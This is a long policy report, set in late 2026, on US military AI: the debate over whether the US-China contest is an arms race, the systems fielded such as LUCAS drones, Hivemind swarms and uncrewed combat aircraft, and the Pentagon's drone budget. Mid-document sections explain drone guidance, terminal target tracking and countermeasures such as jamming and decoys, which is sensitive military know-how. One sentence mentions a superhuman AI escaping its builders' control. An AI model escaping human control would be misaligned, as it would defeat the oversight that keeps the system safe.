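The most basic objection to the January memorandum is that Hegseth assumed there was a race without arguing that there was one. Its unclassified text does not mention China or Russia. Hegseth wrote that the race was "fueled by" commercial innovation in the American private sector, which is evidence that American companies are moving fast but not that a rival army is.

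His defenders can fairly say that an order to subordinates is not the place to prove such a claim, and that the order has a classified annex. At the hearing, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, testified that China was trying to bring AI into command, intelligence, weapons and, to some extent, supply. He added that the United States was doing the same and that "in many cases, we are out in front of them".

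The deterrence argument doesn't depend on an arms race. If China might invade Taiwan, the United States has a reason to build drones even if Chinese planners pay no attention to American AI. But Hegseth used the race to justify the 30-day rule, the waivers and the tolerance for imperfect alignment. If Caine is right about the American lead, the Pentagon may have time to test its systems before using them, unless China is closing the gap quickly.

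## The case that “arms race” is the wrong description

Some scholars reject the assumption behind Hegseth's memorandum. They agree that the United States and China compete in military AI but think "arms race" is the wrong name for this competition. Their reasons don't depend on one another.

### Scharre's spending test

The best-known sceptic is Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, used a definition that Michael Wallace, a political scientist, had published in 1979. On Wallace's definition, two countries are in an arms race if:

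- their military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time;
- military competition drives that growth, and not domestic forces unrelated to the rivalry;
- their foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other;
- their capabilities are roughly comparable.

Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably met the last two conditions, but he thought military AI did not meet the one on spending. Wallace put normal spending growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. In an arms race, growth exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 or 25 percent. Bloomberg Government had found about $5 billion for AI research and development in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, roughly 0.7 percent of the total.

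AI was too small a share of the Pentagon's budget to push total spending up at an abnormal pace. If the Pentagon had doubled its AI research in one year and changed nothing else, its whole budget would have grown by 0.7 percent. This is only indirect evidence, because Wallace's test uses the growth rate of spending.

But historians measure some arms races by a single weapon, as when they count British and German battleships. By that standard, the growth of AI spending matters more than its share. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a May 2026 article, puts the Pentagon's AI budget request at roughly $800 million in 2021 and $1.8 billion in 2024. The request therefore grew about 31 percent a year before adjusting for inflation, far above Wallace's threshold. But the 2021 figure is less than a sixth of Bloomberg's figure for 2020, so the two counts probably cover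 different things. Establishing an arms race would also require a comparable figure for China.

Scharre still held this view in October 2025, when he told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that the competition was "clearly not an arms race" in the academic sense. He cited a Bloomberg estimate, by then a couple of years old, that AI made up about 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget. "That's not even a priority," he said. Two months later, the trade publication Defense One titled another interview with him *Paul Scharre explains the global AI arms race* (2025).

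### A technology like electricity

Scharre also argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internal combustion engine, rather than a weapon. Countries may well be racing to adopt it across their economies, as they once did with industrial machinery, and the military consequences could be large. Europe had 62 percent of the world's manufacturing by 1900, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 percent of the world's land. Scharre expected the most important advantages from AI to come from civilian uses, such as higher productivity and better health care.

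Heather Roff, who studies the ethics of autonomous weapons, wrote in the 2019 article *The Frame Problem* that talk of an arms race "misrepresents the competition going on among countries" (quoted in Scharre). People who hear "arms race" expect two rivals, a count of weapons and a side that is ahead. Competition in AI also involves companies, researchers who move between countries, and software that anyone can download, which a count of weapons leaves out.

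These are good reasons to avoid the phrase "AI arms race", but they don't rule out an arms race in particular weapons that use AI. The internal combustion engine was a general-purpose technology too, and European states still raced to build bombers in the 1930s. The United States and China could race to build autonomous drones while their AI industries competed in the ordinary way.

Scharre prefers to call the current contest an "adoption competition". He told Rodriguez that American AI companies might be six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, but that the US military was perhaps five to ten years behind the companies, so their lead meant nothing on the battlefield. Hegseth's 30-day rule is meant to remove that delay. If it works, the companies' lead will matter much more to the armed forces than Scharre thought.

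### Danger without an arms race

Scharre didn't mean this to be reassuring. He thought the United States and China were in a security dilemma that could lead both to field unsafe systems early.

His main example of how this happens is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Its developers planned 103 tests of a dangerous airflow condition called vortex ring state but ran only 33 under schedule pressure. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 service members in April 2000.

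The Osprey programme's manager blamed a funding deadline for the corners cut in testing, and no rival was about to field a better aircraft of its kind. So armed forces cut corners on testing even when nobody is racing them, and fear of China would add to the existing pressure. Slow procurement doesn't prevent rushed testing. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from conception to first deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

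Scharre also warned of an "arms race in speed", in which each side automates more decisions because the other might, until events move too fast for commanders to control. He was using the term as biologists do when they describe predators and prey evolving to outrun each other. This could happen without either country spending unusual sums, so his own spending test would not detect one of the outcomes he fears most.

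A common reply to the sceptics is that competition can be dangerous whatever people call it. Scharre and others who study the subject would agree. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) argues that a race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes safety precautions less likely.

### A race among American companies

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge who works on the risks of advanced AI, has a different objection. He came to think that the story of a race between the United States and China was largely a fiction, created mostly by Americans. An earlier paper he co-wrote, *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018), distinguished the dangers of talking about a race from those of running one.

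The race here is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or outperform people at most cognitive tasks. In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent, and that its leaders had not made AGI a national priority. The paper argued that the government wanted factories and firms to use existing AI, and that American companies were racing one another to AGI and using China to justify it.

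An article in Transformer notes that the AI+ Initiative, China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy, does not mention AGI. It also contrasts the roughly $2 billion raised by Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone has put into OpenAI. It reports that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", which one of them later concluded was a sales pitch. The article isn't independent support, because its author wrote the underlying research paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh.

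There is also some evidence against him. In 2017, China's government announced that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and China's five-year plan, published in March 2026, mentions exploring ways to reach it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still concluded in October that China was not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public". They were right to add the qualification, since a government with a secret project would look the same in public.

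*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) is a collection of papers that Perry World House commissioned with the research organisation RAND. Its editors, by contrast, treat the race as real and expect it to intensify.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is a better reply to AI companies than to the Pentagon, because the dispute over AGI has little bearing on weapons, whichever side is right. A drone can find a ship without being able to do most human jobs, so China could ignore AGI and still build autonomous weapons as fast as its factories allow.

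### Whether anyone can win

The word "race" suggests a finish line, and the law professors Arbel and Tokson argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that AI has none. Their main evidence is that knowledge about AI spreads to competitors even when companies disclose little. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, because o1 had shown competitors that the approach was worth pursuing. On this view, an American company that speeds up may cause its Chinese rivals to speed up too.

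Arbel and Tokson concede that the leaders in stealth aircraft and in advanced chipmaking machines stayed ahead for decades. Those leads depended on factories, capital and skills that are hard to copy. An AI that could improve itself might also turn a small lead into a lasting one. Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), thinks this is plausible at some point. Arbel and Tokson, however, expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let competitors catch up.

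*The Great AI Game: The Race That Isn't One* (Späth, 2026) calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, despite its subtitle. It also finds that freely available models keep catching up with the best ones within months, which is hard to reconcile with a contest that only one country can win.

The lack of a finish line is an argument against calling the competition a sprint to AGI, but not against calling it an arms race in Wallace's sense. The naval race between Britain and Germany had no finish line either, and both countries could have kept building battleships for as long as they could pay for them.

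Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, accepts that people are racing, but says in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly". In an ordinary arms race, the side with more weapons is better off, but whoever builds the first superhuman AI may gain nothing if it escapes their control. This argument applies less to drones that sink ships, because a navy with more of them probably is stronger.

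### Race talk and regulation

Other scholars care less about whether the label is accurate than about how people use it. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, thinks this belief depends on three false assumptions: that a lead would last, that regulation seriously slows innovation, and that moving faster would make the country safer overall. The title alludes to mutually assured destruction because each country that drops its safeguards encourages the others to drop theirs, which leaves all of them more vulnerable.

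American companies and politicians have for years argued against regulation by invoking a race with China. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models, ran a website, paid for by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, where they warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws made the same argument. The House of Representatives passed the ban, but it did not become law.

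Most of these disputes were about civilian products. The closest military case is Hegseth's memorandum, with its waivers of the Pentagon's own rules.

Race language can also be used to support regulation. The Biden administration used it to justify strict limits on chip exports, which the chipmaker Nvidia called "misguided". Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

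The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two in thirteen months. Abiri takes this as evidence that leads don't last and concludes that speed gains very little. A supporter of speed could use the same figures to argue that a two percent lead is small enough to lose in a pause.

### What new figures could change

Scharre's spending argument is the part of the sceptical case most likely to be out of date. Both his percentages predate 2026, when the Pentagon asked Congress for tens of billions of dollars for autonomous weapons. If Congress provides the money, this spending will be too large to dismiss as 1 percent of the budget. It would still be unclear how much of it counts as AI spending, since a drone's price also covers its body, motor and explosive.

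Wallace counts growth in military spending as an arms race only if military competition drives it. If the spending rises mainly because AI companies lobby for it, as some critics of militarism believe, it isn't an arms race by his definition, however large it becomes. Scharre's comparison with electricity and Roff's objection to the arms race frame don't depend on budgets either. Abiri's performance gap could widen again, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's account of Chinese policy would no longer hold if Beijing began a huge AGI project.

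### How a false belief could start a real race

Suppose American officials wrongly believe that China is racing to field autonomous weapons. They ask for more money, shorten the tests and announce that they want dominance. Chinese planners see the money and hear the announcements but can't tell that the officials are mistaken about China, so they order more weapons as a precaution. American analysts then report a Chinese build-up. The officials' belief is now true, and each government has a good reason to continue.

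Arbel and Tokson call this a "hyperstition", a belief that becomes true because people act on it. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story becomes widely accepted.

In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had very few long-range missiles, but the United States went on to build about a thousand. The Soviet Union then built even more, though it had other reasons too, including its humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis. *Why policymakers should beware claims of new “arms races”*, by Haydn Belfield and a colleague in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, draws on nuclear history to warn against "suboptimal arming", a build-up that poorly matches the dangers a country faces.

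The evidence that this is happening with AI is thin. Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant complained that the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark about civilian policy and doesn't show that the Chinese military changed its plans. If China is arming because it wants Taiwan, it would probably keep arming no matter what American officials said.

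Scharre wanted the United States to keep adopting military AI but stop claiming there was an arms race. He also recommended spending visibly on testing, because a rival is more likely to believe a costly signal than a speech. Hegseth has instead announced a race and cut the Pentagon's testing staff.

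## What the US military has fielded

Readers can compare the Common Dreams essay's claim that the robots are not here with the equipment the armed forces have. The essay may be out of date, because it appeared before the war with Iran and before most Pentagon staff had AI at work.

The table sorts the main publicly known systems by what each can do without a person and how far each had progressed by early December 2026.

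| System | What it does without a person | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial AI models | Drafts, summarises and analyses on request | In daily use |
| Commercial models on classified networks | The same, with secret material | Agreements signed, wide rollout still to come |
| Phalanx and Patriot, defences against missiles and aircraft | Detect, select and fire, in automatic mode | In combat use |
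| LUCAS, a one-way attack drone | Flies to a target that a person has chosen | In combat use |
| LUCAS with swarm software | Flies and coordinates as a group, while a person decides on strikes | In testing |
| Uncrewed combat aircraft | Fly in formation and manoeuvre, while a person approves each shot | In production and testing |
| Drone boats | Follow a route and avoid obstacles | In units, with unreliable software |

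### Chatbots and secret networks

GenAI.mil has far more users than anything else in the table. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and added Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September that only about 80,000 people in the department had been using generative AI when the second Trump administration took office. By September, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million people had used GenAI.mil, and about half a million seemed to use it almost every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

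The official figures don't all agree. A day after Harper's article, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported more users in a single week than Mazol had given for the portal's whole existence. Either the two officials were counting different things or one of them was wrong. Counts of the AI agents that staff have built also vary. An official put the number at 100,000 in April, and about a week later a Pentagon press release claimed "hundreds of thousands". The same release credits the portal with cutting many tasks "from months to days" but gives no example. These numbers show that the software is popular, but not whether it makes the armed forces better at anything.

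Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in September that AI was going into everything and that this scared him because neither the Pentagon nor industry has enough computing capacity to run it all.

GenAI.mil began on an unclassified network, where planning real attacks is not allowed. On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Oracle joined a few hours after the first announcement, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). The agreements cover Impact Level 6 networks, for information up to secret, and Impact Level 7 networks, for more tightly restricted material. Anthropic is not on the list because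 of what DefenseScoop (2026) described as a major contract dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the use of AI in war and surveillance.

Nearly five months later, Mazol still described installation as a future step, saying "we're going to proliferate frontier models" to the secret and top-secret networks. Once the models are installed, analysts will be able to use them to compare intercepted messages with satellite reports or draft a file on a possible target. Like Maven, they would then be decision-support systems, which do not fire weapons themselves. Harper also reported that Maven had passed 100,000 users.

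### Defences that fire by themselves

The American weapons that can do the most without a person are among the oldest. They include the Phalanx gun on Navy ships and the Army's Patriot, a missile battery that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Patriot's radar tracks an object, its computer classifies it by speed, height and path, and in automatic mode the system launches a missile unless the crew intervenes.

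Patriot also provides the best American evidence of what can go wrong. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries mistook a British jet and an American one for missiles and shot both down, killing three airmen. A Pentagon review partly blamed the system's largely automatic operation and crews who had learned to trust the software. Both batteries had human operators, but they had very little time and their screens wrongly identified the jets as missiles.

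### LUCAS in the Iran war

LUCAS, the Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System, is a new American attack drone. The Arizona company SpektreWorks copied it from the Shahed-136, an Iranian drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. LUCAS costs about $35,000 and has around half the Shahed's 1,000-mile range, according to *U.S. Military’s Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Is Getting Hivemind Swarming Capability* (Newdick, 2026).

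Central Command announced a LUCAS squadron for the Middle East on 3 December 2025, and the U.S. Navy launched one of the squadron's drones from the warship USS Santa Barbara later that month. US forces first used LUCAS in combat on 28 February 2026, in the opening strikes on Iran. The operation's targets included Revolutionary Guard command posts, air defences, launch sites and airfields, according to Defense News (2026), but Central Command did not disclose which of them LUCAS hit. Its spokesman also would not say how many drones were used, DefenseScoop reported in *After first combat appearance, LUCAS drones ‘remain ready’*.

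Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the war, called LUCAS "indispensable". Without figures for launches, hits and losses, outsiders can't judge whether he was right. Under one contract, SpektreWorks received $30 million for production in the 2025 budget year, which would buy about 850 drones at $35,000 each.

LUCAS, which Defense News described as an "autonomous kamikaze drone", can fairly be called autonomous in how it flies but not in how it gets its target. Crews have so far launched it at coordinates set in advance, like any other guided weapon, according to Sandboxx's *America's LUCAS kamikaze drones will get a lot scarier*. Newdick likewise reports that the drones in Iran flew without AI pilots.

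TWZ's *American Shahed-136 Clones Sent To Middle East Have Satellite Datalinks, Swarming Capabilities* identified a second version of LUCAS in Pentagon photographs, with a camera in its nose and a small satellite terminal on its back. These could let a distant operator watch through the camera and redirect the drone at a moving target. The Open Source Munitions Portal, a database of weapons photographs, has a March 2026 picture of a LUCAS with what looks like a Starlink antenna (OSMP, 2026). A person chooses the target for both versions, so neither is an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09.

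Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who found continuity in Trump's AI order, helped start the LUCAS drone program in 2024. He told Altman (2026), in *How America's Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Suddenly Became An "Indispensable" Weapon*, that the money for 400 Tomahawk missiles would buy 46,000 LUCAS drones, or 115 for each Tomahawk. The price comparison overstates the drone's value, because the drone carries a much smaller warhead and flies slowly. Horowitz called LUCAS accurate but "pretty easy to shoot down", and he wanted the United States to have both weapons.

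### How the drone reaches its target

Suppose a crew fires a LUCAS at the missile launcher on the valley road from the first section. With the simple version, the attack goes roughly as follows:

1. An officer chooses the launcher as the target, and the crew enters its coordinates and a route.
2. The drone takes off from a catapult, a truck or a ship.
3. On the way, a satellite navigation receiver works out the drone's position. Motion sensors fill the gaps by measuring every turn and change of speed.
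4. Above the coordinates, the drone dives.

The drone does not track the launcher, so if the launcher drives away during the flight, which can take several hours, the drone hits an empty road.

Hitting a moving vehicle takes either a person on a video link or software that can recognise the vehicle. Grey Dynamics' *Cinder*, a profile of another small drone, describes one such program, called Prism SKR. It searches the camera picture for shapes that might be targets and identifies the likely ones. It then estimates where the target is heading and picks a point to hit, such as the engine. The drone steers to keep that point in the middle of the picture, and the software repeats the calculation many times a second until impact. Some missiles have used a simpler version of this for years. The JASSM, an American cruise missile, compares the view from its infrared camera with a stored image of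 the target and corrects its final approach.

Jamming is the most common way to defeat such weapons. Signals from navigation satellites are very faint at ground level, so a cheap transmitter can drown them out, and a more advanced one can send false signals that lead the drone somewhere else. The motion sensors keep working, but their small errors add up, and over hundreds of miles the total error from a cheap set can be much larger than the width of a road. LUCAS has some protection against jamming, but the Pentagon has published no test of it.

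A drone can also navigate by comparing the ground below with stored pictures. The Navy has been testing drones that navigate without satellite signals or a pilot. Seapower Magazine's *Navy Flies Drones Without GPS, Lands Autonomously on Moving Ships* (2026) reported success in October, after engineers had practised indoors over a scale model of a boat. Pictures of the ground don't help much over open sea, where the water looks much the same everywhere.

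Bad weather affects any system that relies on a camera. Low cloud can hide the road until the last seconds of a drone's dive, and infrared cameras work in darkness and some haze but not through thick cloud. Maven's target recognition once performed half as well in snow as in good conditions, and a drone has a worse view than a satellite analyst and no time to look again. In towns, tall buildings repeatedly block the view of a moving vehicle, so the software has to determine whether the lorry that reappears is the same one.

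Decoys work by imitating the features that software uses to identify targets. A rubber launcher with a heater inside can look real to an infrared camera. Decoys fool people too, and Serbian forces deceived NATO pilots with dummy tanks in 1999. But a pilot who spots a decoy can warn the others by radio, while a thousand drones with the same software will keep making the same mistake until somebody updates it.

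Another kind of drone homes in on enemy radar instead of using a camera. It can circle for hours until an air-defence radar switches on, then follow the signal down, even through cloud. The radar's crew can try to evade it by switching the radar off or setting up a dummy transmitter. TWZ thought a radar-hunting LUCAS was a plausible third version but had seen no evidence of one.

### Swarms and the radio link

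The Pentagon is now adding Shield AI's Hivemind AI software to LUCAS drones so that groups of them can divide up tasks, change course and avoid defences together. In an earlier swarm trial in 2016, Navy jets released 103 tiny drones that flew as a group over California, but those drones carried no warheads.

Hivemind's maker planned to start test flights in July 2026 and finish with a fall demonstration in which one operator would direct a swarm. Neither the company nor the Pentagon seems to have published results by early December.

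Accounts differ on what the upgraded drones will be allowed to do. Sandboxx expects them to re-prioritise targets and attack "without any human intervention". Newdick reports that operators keep authority over strikes while the software handles navigation and coordination. Both may be right if Sandboxx is describing what the software could do and Newdick is describing the policy. Under the directive, the swarm's classification depends mainly on where its list of targets comes from. It is still semi-autonomous if an officer approves ten launchers and the drones only divide those launchers among themselves, but it is an autonomous weapon if the drones may add an eleventh launcher that they find on the way.

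Human control of a swarm also depends on radio. Only a few of the drones need a satellite terminal, because the rest can pass messages to them over short distances, so an enemy who jams those few cuts off the whole swarm. The drones could then turn back, carry on to targets that a person had already approved, or look for new ones. If they turn back, jamming is an effective defence, and carrying on works only if the targets stay put. Commanders who expect heavy jamming and moving targets will therefore want drones that can look for new targets, whatever they think of the idea in peacetime. The Army's plans point towards such conditions. *The Army's Plan For Employing LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Against Its Adversaries* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that the Army wants to use LUCAS in the Pacific and Europe against targets that include warships, which can move before the drones arrive.

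### Uncrewed combat aircraft and boats

The most ambitious American project is the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed jet that would fly alongside crewed fighters and carry the same missiles. In June 2026 the Air Force ordered two models into production, General Atomics' FQ-42A and Anduril's FQ-44A. Trevithick (2026), in *USAF Orders Both General Atomics’ FQ-42 And Anduril’s FQ-44 Into Production*, called the project "still a high-risk program". By July the first FQ-44A had come off the line at Anduril's new factory in Ohio, according to The Aviationist (2026). The Air Force plans to field about 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and 1,000 in all.

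Tests in late 2026 went well:

- On 26 October, Hivemind flew several of the aircraft in formation, a few weeks after the pilot of an F-22 fighter had directed an FQ-44A from the cockpit, according to Comoglio (2026), in *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*.
- The same software carried out tactics for attacking aircraft beyond visual range, as Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*.
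- Around the end of November, a prototype FQ-42A fired an air-to-air missile from its internal weapons bay over the Mojave Desert, according to Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*.

In the last of these tests, the aircraft fired a real missile at a digital target, which showed that it could release a missile safely but not that it could find an enemy who was trying to hide. The FQ-44A prototype had also fired at a digital target, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* stresses that people kept control of the weapon's release. The Air Force calls the aircraft "semi-autonomous", which fits the directive as long as a person approves each target.

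The Air Force ordered production of the aircraft four months early, before their software was finished. On the day it announced the orders, it also picked three companies, Anduril, RTX-Collins and Shield AI, to continue developing the software that will fly the mission. They got six months to come as close as they could to the standard for first operational use, and the Air Force will then narrow the field again, according to Aviation Week. Software is easier to replace than a wing, so this is less risky than building an untested airframe, but the Air Force is still buying aircraft before it knows how well they will fight.

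The Navy already has drone boats in its units, most of them small craft for patrol and surveillance. Their software has had problems even without enemy jamming. In a test off California in the summer of 2025, one boat stalled and another drove into its side and over its deck. In another accident that summer, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water.

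### What Replicator delivered

Replicator, the Pentagon programme that Kathleen Hicks announced in 2023, was meant to field thousands of these machines by August 2025 to offset China's advantage in numbers. It was expected to cost about $1 billion over two years. By the deadline, it had delivered hundreds, and the Pentagon has kept the exact number secret.

The Wall Street Journal reported several reasons in September 2025. Some of the systems were unreliable, and others cost too much or took too long to make in large numbers. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could control many drones from different companies at once. Horowitz, whose office had promoted Replicator, gave Altman a more general explanation. He said the armed forces had been used to buying small numbers of the best weapons since the end of the Cold War and found it hard to accept "second-best" ones.

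Even if Replicator had fully succeeded, it would not have fielded thousands of autonomous weapons, because "autonomous" in the programme's announcements often meant only that a machine could fly or sail by itself. The best-known weapon it bought, the Switchblade 600, is a loitering munition whose operator watches a video feed and picks the target.

LUCAS was less ambitious than Replicator and did better. It went from a public demonstration to operational use in seven months, partly because its first version didn't need the coordination software that delayed Replicator. If the problem was the software, money alone may not solve it, and the Hivemind trials will be a better measure of progress than the number of drones in stock.

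### Autonomous homing in Ukraine

Ukraine is ahead of the United States in using such software in battle. Pilots there lose many small drones in the last few hundred metres, where jamming is strongest and hills or buildings block the radio signal. Ukrainian forces therefore fit some drones with software that follows a target the pilot has marked on the screen, even if the link fails. Once a person has set the task, small groups of armed drones have also selected which of them would attack first and when. Russia has gone at least as far with the V2U, the drone that CSIS placed closest to full autonomy.

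Shield AI's president, Brandon Tseng, told Newdick that the company had shipped hundreds of AI pilots to Ukraine over several months. He claimed that ten out of ten drones with the software now hit their targets, compared with one in ten before. The claim is hard to believe as stated, because Tseng sells the software and no weapon hits every time against an enemy who adapts.

But even if the software worked far less well, it would save money for an army that loses thousands of drones a month. One of the drones costs $8,000, including about $1,000 for the AI pilot. Without the AI pilot, at one hit in ten, each hit costs $70,000. With it, each hit costs less than that if the hit rate is above about 11.5 percent.

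Ukraine also adopts software faster. Tseng said that fitting an AI pilot to a Ukrainian one-way attack drone took eight weeks, whereas LUCAS reflects about two years of work with the Pentagon. This is partly because Ukrainian units learn within days whether something works, and partly because a country fighting for survival will tolerate failures that an American safety office would not. In most of the Ukrainian systems, a person chooses the target, as with a fire-and-forget missile, but the systems are sold at a small fraction of a missile's price.

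### Whether the robots are here

Strictly defined, an autonomous battlefield robot moves around a battlefield, finds targets that no person has picked out, and attacks them. By that definition, the Common Dreams essay was right about American forces in 2025 and, as far as public evidence shows, still is. The hardest case is the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, in service since 2018. After launch it can steer around defences and distinguish its target from other ships nearby, but its crew chooses that target beforehand. Walking robots have only been tested, as in the Army's 2024 trial in Saudi Arabia of a four-legged machine with a rifle.

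The Pentagon's definition is wider because it doesn't require an autonomous weapon to move around. Phalanx meets this definition, so the United States has autonomous weapons in this sense.

A loose definition of a robot is any machine that flies to a target and destroys it without a pilot. LUCAS fits that definition, but so do the Tomahawks that American ships fired at Baghdad in 1991, so it can't help us decide whether anything changed in 2026. Such attacks did become cheaper, which matters a great deal to a rival that has to shoot the weapons down.

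The strict claim could also become false without any advance in AI. If a LUCAS were fitted with a radar seeker and sent to circle over a coast and attack the first air-defence radar that switched on, it would be an autonomous weapon under all of these definitions. Israel has sold drones that work this way since the 1990s.

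## Whether AI is adding to US military commitments

US forces have few autonomous weapons beyond their older missile defences, but in April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for enough money to change that. For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, it requested $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that had received $225.9 million the year before. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) puts the increase at 24,070 percent. The group, which the Pentagon set up in 2025, absorbed Replicator, the drone programme that fell short of its target. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that officials have been "tight-lipped" about what the group does.

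The government isn't committed to a budget request until Congress appropriates the money and the Pentagon signs contracts. The commitment becomes harder to undo once an organisation's staff and budget depend on it.

### What the Pentagon asked for

The 242-fold increase is real, but it overstates the change. The group was only part of the Pentagon's work on autonomy, for which the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion in 2026, according to Toh and Ayoub. ExecutiveGov puts the total 2027 request for drones and counter-drone defences at more than $74 billion, about three times the 2026 level. The Pentagon also described most of the group's money as a "multi-year investment", so the 242-fold figure compares several years of planned spending with one year's budget.

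The details are in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), which divides $53.6 billion for "Drone Dominance" into five parts:

| Part | $ billion | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 16.9 | Uncrewed aircraft, boats, submarines and ground vehicles |
| Defence against drones | 14.4 | Interceptors and other protection for more than 250 sites |
| Logistics | 13.5 | Leased sites and thousands of modular containers |
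| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 | Software that lets the machines work together |
| Force generation | 4.3 | Operators, planners, exercises and upkeep |

Only the $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy is mainly for software, of the kind that Replicator struggled to find. More than a quarter of the money would defend American bases and other sites against drones. The Pentagon also requested $46 billion for AI computing centres, $2.4 billion for a classified project called "AI-Enabled Deterrence", and $500 million for Hegseth's pace-setting projects.

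The Pentagon requested $1.45 trillion in total. (The White House (2026) figure of $1.5 trillion also counts defence spending by other departments.) Of the Pentagon's request, $1.1 trillion was ordinary annual spending and $350 billion was to come through reconciliation, the procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending by simple majority. A much larger share of the group's request, $53.6 billion or 98 percent, was to come through reconciliation, with $1 billion in the annual budget.

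The group's share of the total therefore depends almost entirely on reconciliation. The share is 3.8 percent with reconciliation (54.6 divided by 1,450) and 0.09 percent without it (1 divided by 1,100). Adding the computing centres and the other two AI items raises the share with reconciliation to 7.1 percent and leaves the share without it unchanged.

Under the full request, Scharre's figure of about 1 percent for AI's share of the Pentagon's budget would have been out of date. But the 0.09 percent doesn't confirm that figure, because the annual budget also pays for autonomy outside the group, such as the Air Force's uncrewed combat aircraft.

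Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, told reporters that so much of the money was in the reconciliation plan because the Pentagon would have more freedom over when to spend it, the increase was meant to happen only once, and drone technology was changing quickly. Representative Ken Calvert, the Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on defence spending, was unconvinced and told Air Force officials that he would put priority needs "either in the base budget or in the supplemental", according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026).

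### What Congress had done by December

By early September, the full House, the Senate Armed Services Committee and the House Appropriations Committee had each backed the $1 billion in the annual request. The Pentagon wanted the other $53.6 billion in a separate bill, so none of them had rejected it. The Senate Armed Services Committee also proposed restricting the group's funds, along with Hegseth's travel budget, until the Pentagon delivered reports that Congress had already required by law.

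The separate bill never passed. On 9 June two senior Republican appropriators, Susan Collins and Mitch McConnell, indicated that the Senate was unlikely to pass another defence reconciliation bill (Novelly, 2026, *‘A terrible risk’*). Trump criticised McConnell and called on Republicans to pass the $350 billion "IMMEDIATELY". Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the defence spending subcommittee, had already complained that Trump had picked "the highest number he could fathom" (Arms Control Association, *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request*). By 23 November Coons thought Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation and expected a total nearer $1 trillion (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*). Democrats take control of both houses in January and are unlikely to revive the plan.

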